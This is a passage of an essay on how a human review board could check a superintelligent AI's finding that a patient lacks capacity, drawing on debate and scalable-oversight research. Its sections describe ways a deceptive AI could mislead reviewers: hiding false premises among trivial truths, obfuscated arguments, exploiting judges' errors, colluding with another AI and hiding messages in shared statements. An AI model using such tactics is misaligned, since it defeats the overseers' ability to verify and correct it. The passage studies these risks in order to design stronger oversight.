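where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Twenty checks raise the probability to 95 per cent. It doesn't matter which four premises are false, or whether the AI chose them to look convincing, so long as the list was final before the Board made its draw.

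Board members will make mistakes. If they miss a false premise one time in five, the chance that ten checks expose at least one falls from 70 to 60 per cent. They may also reject a true premise. If that happens 2 per cent of the time, ten checks of a list containing only true premises have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent, chance of producing at least one false alarm. The table shows the effect of more checks.

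| Premises checked | Four false, Board makes no mistakes | Four false, Board misses one in five | One false, Board makes no mistakes | All true, Board wrongly fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 60% | 25% | 18% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 33% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 55% |

If the Board checked every premise and rejected a finding whenever one failed, it would reject more than half of the findings whose premises are all true. It could reduce this problem by having a second member recheck every failure and counting a premise as false only if both members agree. If their mistakes are independent, the risk of a false alarm in ten checks falls from 18 per cent to 0.4 per cent, while the chance of exposing at least one of four false premises falls from 60 per cent to 51 per cent. The second check is probably worthwhile, but the second member shouldn't hear the first one's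 opinion beforehand, or their mistakes won't be independent.

A false premise, such as a wrong scan date, should not always invalidate a finding. It makes sense to correct the premise and rerun the assessment, as with the edited transcripts. Even if the finding stands, an assessor that gets a simple fact wrong warrants some extra checks.

Suppose for simplicity that a finding is wrong whenever it relies on a false premise. With both kinds of mistake and no second member, ten checks would lead the Board to reject 67 per cent of findings with four false premises and 18 per cent of findings with none, which is meaningful review by a comfortable margin. The Board would reject 35 per cent of findings with one false premise, still more than the 18 per cent with none. But in about 15 of every 35 such rejections, it would have objected only to true premises. Its stated grounds would then be mistaken,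 and an appeal court might well restore the finding.

### Where the calculation fails

The Board can check the 24 recorded facts, but it must decide before the 13 predictions can be tested, and no record can confirm the three premises about law and value. If the AI had been deliberately misleading, it would have put the falsehoods in those 16 premises. The Board could then check all 24 facts correctly and find nothing wrong.

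The AI also shouldn't control what goes on the list. If it added 160 trivial truths, such as the colour of the chair in the interview room, four false premises would be hidden among 200, and ten checks would find at least one only 19 per cent of the time. In the timetable example, the organiser writes the list herself. Ms A's lawyer could do something similar by striking out premises that make no difference to the finding.

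The error rates are another weak point. A Board might estimate that it misses one false premise in five, based on its record with human assessors, but a superintelligence's false premises could be much harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues require the reviewer to be reliable whatever the AI does, including when it gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder. They point out that an average success rate is not evidence of that.

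The formula is no help when the finding depends on an overall pattern. Suppose again that the AI infers incapacity from small cues in Ms A's speech, such as her pauses, and reports the length of every pause correctly. F is then zero, so the Board has no chance of finding a false premise, however many it checks. The mistake, if there is one, is in the step from the pattern to the conclusion. The Board would also find nothing false in a slanted selection of true facts.

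Breaking an argument into pieces can hide its faults even when the pieces are simple. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable. (Debates between AIs run into a related difficulty when an argument is too long for the judge to check.)

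Even if the Board can't inspect the inference from Ms A's pauses, it can look for other things that should be true if the inference is right. If she can't relate the risk to herself, this should show in her answers to new questions, and people who can relate the risk to themselves should answer those questions differently.

### Four kinds of evidence to require

No law appears to specify what evidence an AI's capacity finding requires. An original proposal, which no board has tried, is to require traceable records, predictions registered before a fresh interview, retesting of the person with support, and results of the same test given to adults whose capacity nobody doubts.

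#### Traceable records

The AI should cite a specific place in a complete recording or an original document for every factual premise. From the day of the interview, the hospital or the Board should keep its own copy that the AI can't access, because a superintelligence could presumably produce a convincing fake. Ms A's lawyer should get the whole recording, not just the passages the AI cites.

With a complete recording, the Board can look for omissions, which it can't find by checking the AI's list. It can draw answers at random from the interview and check whether the AI took proper account of them. If Ms A gave 60 answers and the AI left out 12 careful ones, a random sample of ten would have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of the 12. Board members would still have to do the ordinary human work of recognising a careful answer.

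An assessor can keep good records and still lack information it needs. In the Turkish study, Aydogan and colleagues had two forensic specialists separately extract the facts of each case using a fixed template and settle their differences with a senior colleague. The summaries still left out whether the person had asked for guardianship. So the AI should also state what it looked for and couldn't find. In Ms A's case, that might include any earlier conversation about dementia with her own doctor, or any sign of how she has weighed other medical risks.

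#### Predictions registered before a fresh interview

Scoring an assessor's predictions over many cases can build up its record. The Board can also use predictions to test the finding about Ms A herself, provided the AI can't revise its explanation afterwards. Her lawyer writes new questions, and the AI deposits its predictions with the Board, including which answers would count as a success or a failure. A clinician who hasn't seen the predictions then interviews Ms A, and someone who also hasn't seen them marks her answers.

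Having the lawyer write the questions, like having other people state the Riemann hypothesis, prevents the AI from picking a target it is bound to hit. A psychiatrist who has read the same records should also register predictions. If both the psychiatrist and the AI predict that Ms A will refuse the implant again, the AI's success is no evidence that it has seen anything in her speech that a human would miss.

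The most useful questions help distinguish a person who merely disbelieves the AI from one who can't appreciate the risk. The interviewer might ask, "Suppose the forecast were right. What would your life be like at 75 without the implant?" Someone who thinks the forecast is wrong should be able to describe needing daily care. But this question isn't enough by itself, since a patient who believes her gangrenous foot is healthy may still be able to explain what would happen if it weren't.

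So the interviewer also has to ask why Ms A thinks the forecast doesn't apply to her. "They can't know that about one person" is a reason many sensible people would give. "Only people who worry about dementia get it" is more concerning, especially if she still believes it after a clear explanation. If the AI predicted the second kind of answer and she gives the first, that is evidence against its account of her mind.

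#### Retesting with support

The Board should see how Ms A does after real help, and the AI shouldn't choose that help alone. It isn't obvious which kinds of help work. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, interviewed 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease about a hypothetical drug treatment, using an adapted MacCAT-T. A randomly chosen half also saw a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the drug in its box. These aids made no significant difference to their scores, although patients who had tried them beforehand had all called them helpful.

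This doesn't show that support is useless, because each group had only about 15 people and the patients overall already averaged 5.08 out of 6 for understanding, which left little room to improve. Vossberg and colleagues also describe earlier research with mixed results. In one study, explaining the information again out loud was associated with better understanding. In another, illustrations confused older patients.

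The Board therefore shouldn't conclude much from one failed attempt with a leaflet or a diagram. If Ms A has had two or three quite different kinds of explanation, one of them from someone she trusts, and still can't say how refusing might turn out badly, the finding has better support. If she can say it after the second explanation, she was able to all along with suitable help, and the AI mistook a poor explanation for an inability. Repeated sessions might merely teach her the right words, so the last interviewer should put the question in a new way, for instance by asking her to explain the choice to a friend.

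#### Giving the same test to other adults

The fourth requirement is meant to detect whether the AI's standard for capacity has gradually risen too high. The AI, or a clinician following its protocol, gives the same interview to a group of adults whose capacity nobody doubts, and the AI marks their answers by the rules it used for Ms A. If many fail, the AI has raised the standard above ordinary human ability, which is the danger in Wikler's argument about superior minds.

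For comparison, Vossberg and colleagues also gave their interview to 30 healthy people, many of them probably relatives of the patients. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found a significant difference between the groups in understanding, where the healthy group averaged 5.50 out of 6, but not in appreciation, reasoning or expressing a choice. The MacCAT-T has no validated pass marks, so an assessor is free to set one. An assessor that required full marks for understanding would have failed some people with no sign of dementia.

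Suppose 50 adults take Ms A's test and 30 fail. The Board would then have good reason to reject the finding, even without understanding how the AI reached it. If none fail, the Board can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of similar people would. That would remove one objection to the finding, but it wouldn't show that Ms A lacks capacity, since she may have failed for some other reason.

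Choosing the comparison group takes care. In Vossberg's study, the healthy people were on average seven years younger than the patients, and far fewer had been to university. They were also answering questions about an illness they didn't have, so it is unclear what appreciation means for them. The best comparison for Ms A would be people of about her age who received a similar forecast and said yes to the implant. Nobody questioned their capacity, perhaps because nobody had a reason to. To prevent the AI from marking them more leniently than Ms A, the Board should remove the final choice from every transcript, including hers, and mix hers in with the rest. A superintelligence might still guess which transcript was hers, so a human should check a few transcripts by applying the AI's written marking rules to them.

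A defender of the AI could reply that a high failure rate doesn't show that the standard is wrong. Brain implants that prevent dementia are new and strange, and perhaps most people can't appreciate what accepting or refusing one would lead to. That may be true, but the law presumes that adults have capacity, and a standard that most adults fail would reverse that presumption for everyone offered the implant. The defender would also have to accept that most people who agreed to the implant never validly consented, because patients need capacity to consent to surgery as well as to refuse it.

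## Giving the person an AI advocate

The Board could do all this checking and still look in the wrong places. Ms A's lawyer might read the 40 premises without noticing the bad one, because the lawyer is also much less capable than the assessor. An AI as capable as the assessor might notice it, and it wouldn't have to teach the Board any neurology. If it could show that the finding depends on a remark 31 minutes into the interview that the assessor had misunderstood, the Board members could play the remark and judge for themselves.

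### Why an equal opponent might be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest of this kind, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Each gives its answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which said the most true and useful things. One can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

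"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, but if Alaska's defender had a better objection, it would have used it. A single line of argument between strong opponents is therefore evidence about all the arguments they didn't make. The judge is like a novice at the board game Go, who can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end.

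A short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose an AI claims to have counted all the prime numbers below a trillion. Its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They split that half the same way, and after about 40 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and whether that last number is prime.

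Irving and colleagues generalize the point with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one AI gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

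The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer. It also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake, none of which would be true at Ms A's hearing. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They also warn that the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other couldn't refute.

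"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test of the idea on images of handwritten digits, with a judge program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it identified 88.9 per cent. But the liar had to say before the game began which false digit it would defend. When it could change its claim during the game, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. This is a good reason to have the assessor put its grounds in writing before Ms A's advocate replies.

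### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can sometimes hide a flaw so well that its opponent knows it is there but can't point to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An AI claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test and learn that the claim is false. But the AI splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. To find the false statement, the opponent would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If it guesses, it will probably challenge an interval that really has no factor in it. This is called an obfuscated argument, and it has also appeared in experiments.

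The assessor's inference from Ms A's pauses could have this form. Her other answers might make her advocate confident that the conclusion is wrong, but the advocate might be unable to say which of several thousand cues misled the assessor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to solve this by changing what the opponent has to do. The prover, which would be the assessor in Ms A's case, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator, her advocate, only has to state how probable each claim is, not find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a human can judge directly. The prover is rewarded only if it got the direction right, and the reward depends on how large the estimator's error was.

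Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. So the prover gains very little by hiding a flaw, even from itself. An argument that nobody can fault or confirm therefore counts against whoever made it, as the burden of proof in capacity law requires.

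The disadvantage is that some sound arguments also fail. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. A finding that needs all 40 of its premises has a ρ of 40, so a 1 per cent doubt about each could add up to a 40 per cent doubt about the finding. If the finding would survive the loss of any nine premises, ρ is 4, and the same doubts add up to at most 4 per cent. The procedure therefore favours an assessor with several separate grounds over one with a long chain of reasoning.

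This result is theoretical and needs some caution. The definition of stability in the first version caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers later corrected. The procedure also has to end in a question that people can answer correctly, so it can't help with a dispute that never reaches such a question.

### What happened when people judged debates

Early experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding information from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had AI debaters argue about a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't read. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every procedure. But the debaters knew more than the judges without necessarily reasoning better, so the experiment is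 closer to a psychiatrist addressing a lay board than to a superintelligence addressing one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) didn't hide any information from the people making the judgements. They analysed 507 judgements by people recruited online, about ten scientific subjects such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

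| Procedure | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was just 57.6 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 92 people, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 47 to 68 per cent. Part of the gain also comes from the group's unusually low starting accuracy.

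The direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence for debate. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched from right to wrong. After a consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence in the consultancy group rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, so talking to one persuasive AI made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

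Reviewing an AI's finding without an opposing AI is essentially a consultancy. Zhang and colleagues make this point about anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. They add that many of the mistakes in earlier consultancies with human judges happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. However, the consultants in those experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and an assessor that was usually right would mislead the Board much less often.

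Debate most helped people who started with a false belief about the general subject. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, though most still chose the wrong statement. Accuracy rose from 62 to 70 per cent among people who started with a true belief. A debate might likewise change the minds of some Board members who arrive convinced that the AI is always right, but leave many unpersuaded.

The voting results look more promising, but Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate and never met. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more groups than a plain majority. When people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. For Ms A, these results favour a panel of three or five over a single member, with each member writing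 down a view before hearing the others'.

The experiment gives little support for having a weaker but trusted AI judge the debate for the Board. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

### When a critic is worth hearing

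Adding an opponent doesn't always help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models answer programming and logic problems. A critic, which was free to agree, commented on each answer, and weaker models judged whether the answers were correct. The study tested whether this would produce better reward signals, the marks that developers use to train a model. Compared with consultancy, which had no critic, adding the critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

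In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its comments without checking them. One of these judges did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds for people, a human lawyer who understands the assessor no better than the Board does would add little on technical questions. A highly capable AI advocate might even lead the Board to check less for itself.

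A more cooperative procedure has also done well. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult questions on which two expert models disagreed and one of them was right. In the cooperative version, the two models looked for the particular premise or step they disagreed about, and either could change its answer. Weaker AI judges were then right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent when the experts wrote separate opinions with no exchange between them. After a debate, the judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time, about the same as picking one of the two experts at random.

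The study doesn't justify having Ms A's advocate negotiate with her assessor. The expert models nearly always ended up agreeing, and one judge that was checked accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong, so it was hardly reviewing anything. Always following the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, slightly more than the cooperative procedure, although a judge wouldn't know in advance which model that was. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are sincere. The Board could use the first half of the method and ask both AIs for a joint note of exactly where they disagree. But the AIs shouldn't be able to settle the case, because the Board would probably approve whatever they agreed on, and Ms A would no longer have an advocate opposing the finding.

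The results so far come from fairly modest capability gaps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds as the gap widens, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. With a 400-point lead, the stronger side should win about ten contests in eleven. At that gap, the paper estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge choosing at random. The gap between a superintelligence and a board would presumably be much larger.

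More encouragingly, more capable judges did better on the study's main set of questions, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. The judge's ability to follow the arguments may therefore matter more than the debaters' cunning. The study used models available by early 2025, and it would be rash to assume the result holds for a superintelligence.

### What carries over to a capacity hearing

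These experiments all used questions with a known answer. Carro and colleagues left out subjective ones because a change in someone's opinion on such a question wouldn't show that their judgement had improved. So the experiments give no evidence that an AI advocate would help the Board decide how much ability is enough. Two AIs could argue about that without reaching a fact that settles it, and the more persuasive one might win.

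The Board could reduce this danger by asking each AI to state in one sentence what level of ability it thinks the law requires, and leaving human lawyers to argue about that level. The drawback is that an AI might have a good moral argument that no lawyer would think of. The AI advocate could give such an argument to the lawyer in advance, but the Board shouldn't rely on it if the lawyer can't explain it in her own words.

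A capacity hearing suits debate better than the experiments did in one respect, because Ms A is in the room. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. The prediction that Ms A will have dementia within ten years has the same problem, because the Board can't see in time whether it is right. But much of the argument about appreciation can end with the Board asking her a question.

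Suppose the assessor says that Ms A can't picture herself needing care. Her advocate points out that she said she would hate her sister to have to wash her. The assessor replies that Ms A was repeating a sentence from a leaflet. The advocate answers that the leaflet doesn't cover money, and suggests asking her how she would pay for a carer. A board member asks her, and everyone hears the answer. If Ms A explains that she would have to sell her flat, the assessor's point looks weak, and the Board can see that without understanding how either AI analysed her speech.

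This won't always work so well. Ms A might be frightened or tired, and a superintelligence could choose a question it knew she would answer badly. The board member should therefore decide how to word the question and ask more than one. The advocate could also have coached her, so the Board should be able to ask questions that neither AI has suggested.

### Designing Ms A's advocate

No tribunal appears to provide an AI advocate, so its duties have to be worked out from the experiments and from what the people who help patients now do.

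In Ontario, a rights adviser doesn't argue the patient's case, a lawyer argues for what the client wants, and an amicus is a lawyer who assists the court without representing either side. In the case that Carolino describes, an amicus argued on appeal that the doctor should have made sure the patient got fresh advice within 48 hours of saying he would apply, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. None of these three roles includes finding a hidden mistake in a superintelligence's reasoning.

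#### Her instructions or her interests

The advocate should follow Ms A's instructions, as her lawyer would. An advocate that pursued her best interests might decide that the implant would be good for her and stop opposing the finding. She would then have two AIs judging her and none on her side, and the advocate would be making a decision that the hearing is supposed to protect her right to make.

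An advocate that follows instructions will object to every finding its client dislikes, including correct ones, and this is a serious argument against using one. In Irving and colleagues' design nobody has to lie, because each debater chooses what to defend and both may give the same answer. Elasky and colleagues also let their critic agree, so its objections gave the judge some information. Ms A's advocate has no such freedom, so the Board should give no weight to the fact that it objects, only to what the Board can verify in the objection. The advocate should also be forbidden to say anything it believes to be false, even if Ms A asks it to.

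If Ms A were delirious and couldn't give instructions, the advocate could act more like an amicus and test whether the assessor had proved its case, without claiming to know what she wants.

The AI advocate might also be more persuasive than anyone she has met. It could talk her into a challenge she doesn't want, or out of one she does. Her human lawyer should take her instructions in person, without the AI present, and then pass them on to it.

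#### Equal access

The advocate needs the full recording, the original scans and the chance to question Ms A directly. It should also be able to run the assessor on edited transcripts, since that may be the quickest way to find which remark determined the finding.

Giving the advocate as much computing power as the assessor may not be enough. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the estimator is only guaranteed to keep up with the prover if it can do more computing, and the amount the proof allows for grows more than eightfold with each extra claim the prover can make at once. That amount is sufficient in theory, and an actual advocate might need much less, but the growth is a reason to make the assessor present its case two or three claims at a time. The advocate should also have enough time, which could be difficult if the assessor has studied Ms A for months and the hearing is next week.

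#### One strong point, stated briefly

The advocate should begin with its strongest point, in perhaps 100 words, and say how the Board can check it. A useful opening might be: "The assessor says Ms A never mentioned any disadvantage of refusing. Play the recording from 31:10. She says she might not recognise her sister." The Board can check this in under a minute.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening comment produced nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairs, further rounds of argument left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A short duty also stops the advocate from overwhelming the Board with objections. It isn't enough when a finding is wrong because of many small weaknesses, none of them decisive. In those cases, the advocate should say so and state how confident it is of each weakness, as Irving and colleagues suggest for arguments that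 combine weak evidence.

Developers will want to train advocates to win, but an advocate rewarded for every finding it overturned might learn to tell boards what they like to hear. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training it against a critic largely prevented this and made it more accurate, but the researchers warn that without limits on the debaters, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. It would be safer to train the advocate on practice cases with known answers and reward it only for correct objections.

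### When both AIs make the same mistake

If the assessor and the advocate were trained on the same material, they may miss the same errors. Both might have learned to take a refusal of treatment as a sign of incapacity, a bias the Maudsley clinicians suspected in themselves. The advocate would then not object when the assessor made that mistake.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 findings contain a serious flaw, and the advocate misses one flaw in five. If its mistakes are unrelated to the assessor's, 20 flawed findings get past it. But if half the flaws come from something both AIs learned, the advocate might miss all 50 of those and ten of the others, letting 60 through. It might still catch four in five ordinary mistakes planted in a test, which would lead the Board to expect 20 missed findings instead of 60.

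Using an AI from a different developer should help. Some related evidence comes from Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges. When all seven judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 per cent. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

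Using a copy of the assessor could have advantages, though. Irving and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same underlying model because this guarantees an even match. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not always easy to refute. A rival company's AI might be weaker, and the assessor's developer might refuse to let it read the assessor's internal activity. The Board could use a copy to search for lies and an outside advocate to argue Ms A's case.

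Even AIs from different companies may have been trained on the same textbooks, so the Board should measure how often they make mistakes on the same cases. It could give both AIs 100 pairs of interviews, with the two interviews in each pair differing only in whether the person accepts or refuses treatment. If each AI wrongly changes its finding in ten of the pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated, both should be wrong on about one pair. If both are wrong on eight, the advocate adds little as a second opinion about refusals.

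Two AIs could also cooperate deliberately. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, and Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both sides for appearing honest, since they could then agree on the same lie. The Board should make the two AIs communicate only through statements that everyone can read, though superintelligences might hide messages in those statements. If only one company had a superintelligence, the advocate would have to be either a copy of the assessor or a weaker AI. Ms A might do best with the weaker AI if it had a good record of finding mistakes planted in the assessor's work.

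## When to overrule the finding

After the checks and the advocate's objections, the Board has to confirm or overrule the finding that Ms A lacks capacity, and the answer may not be obvious. For example, the advocate may have found nothing it can prove, but the Board members have spent an hour with Ms A and think she fully understands what she is refusing.

MacIntyre and colleagues describe a dilemma. Someone has to answer for overriding a patient's choice, which is a reason to give the treating doctor the final say over the AI. But if the AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it may harm patients, like a junior doctor who disregards a senior one. They think guidelines on when a doctor may overrule an algorithm are essential. A board would need them too, and nobody can write them without some idea of how much weight to give a human's disagreement with a better assessor.

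### What happens when people can overrule an AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

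The combination of people and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 81 per cent accurate on birds alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On hotel reviews they were only 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with help, so the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, on any question where a superintelligence is far ahead, the Board would be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

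Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, and the results varied a lot between experiments.

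Doctors don't seem to be an exception. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76 for doctors using it and 74 for doctors without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI helped doctors with diagnosis, but did not show that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone.

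In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but still scored below the leading models alone, and they often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the model's output as they had used it. So the doctors knew things that the model had missed. But a board can't combine its opinion with the AI's in that way, because one is that Ms A has capacity and the other is that she doesn't.

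There are counterexamples. In a question-answering experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on the team and little more than a third for the people alone. However, only 7.7 per cent of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers. The people seem to have contributed mainly by choosing well between two AIs, which is encouraging for a hearing with an AI advocate but is little evidence for overruling both AIs.

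Bail judges are probably the closest comparison to the Board, since they are officials with a legal power to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. It estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had made the decisions and released the same share of people as each judge. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance.

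The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They appear to have made good use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

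Angelova and colleagues' study of judges suggests that some people should be allowed to overrule an algorithm and most shouldn't. But the study could identify the good judges only because there was a record of whether defendants turned up for trial and stayed out of trouble. No later event shows whether a capacity finding was right, so nobody could pick out the best tenth of Board members in the same way.

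### What a disagreement is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for combining the AI's finding with the reviewer's opinion. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, then

odds of incapacity = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the finding × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's opinion

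Suppose the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who have capacity and about people who lack it. It reports incapacity for 99 per cent of those who lack capacity and 1 per cent of those who have it, so its finding has a likelihood ratio of 99. The reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, and after meeting Ms A she thinks that Ms A has capacity. She would form that opinion of 20 per cent of people who lack capacity and 80 per cent of those who have it, so her opinion has a likelihood ratio of one quarter. If the odds were even beforehand, they are now

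1 × 99 × ¼ = 24.75

or about 25 to 1 that Ms A lacks capacity, even though the reviewer disagrees.

Suppose that, of 1,000 findings of incapacity, 990 are right and ten are wrong. The reviewer disagrees with eight of the wrong ones and 198 of the right ones. If she overrules every finding she disagrees with, she corrects eight mistakes but makes 198 new ones, and accuracy falls from 99 per cent to 80 per cent.

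This reviewer is conducting meaningful review if she can state her grounds, because she overrules 80 per cent of the wrong findings and only 20 per cent of the right ones. But she still does far more harm than good if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Meaningful review therefore doesn't justify a power to overrule unless the reviewer is also accurate enough, compared with the assessor, for her corrections to outweigh the mistakes she adds.

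A reviewer who did this calculation would stop using her own impressions to overrule findings. Her opinion could outweigh the AI's only if she were more than 99 per cent accurate, so she would reason that her best policy is to defer to the AI and confirm every finding.

### What changes the odds

The figure of 25 to 1 depends on generous assumptions. The table shows how the figure changes under different ones, for a reviewer who is still 80 per cent accurate and still disagrees with the finding.

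| Assumptions about the finding | Odds of incapacity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even prior odds, AI 99% accurate | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| Only 5% of those assessed lack capacity | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| Even prior odds, 5% chance that the AI would report incapacity regardless | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| Even prior odds, AI equally likely to be 99% or 80% accurate | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 5% lack capacity, and 5% chance that the AI would report incapacity regardless | 1 to 4.6 | 18% |

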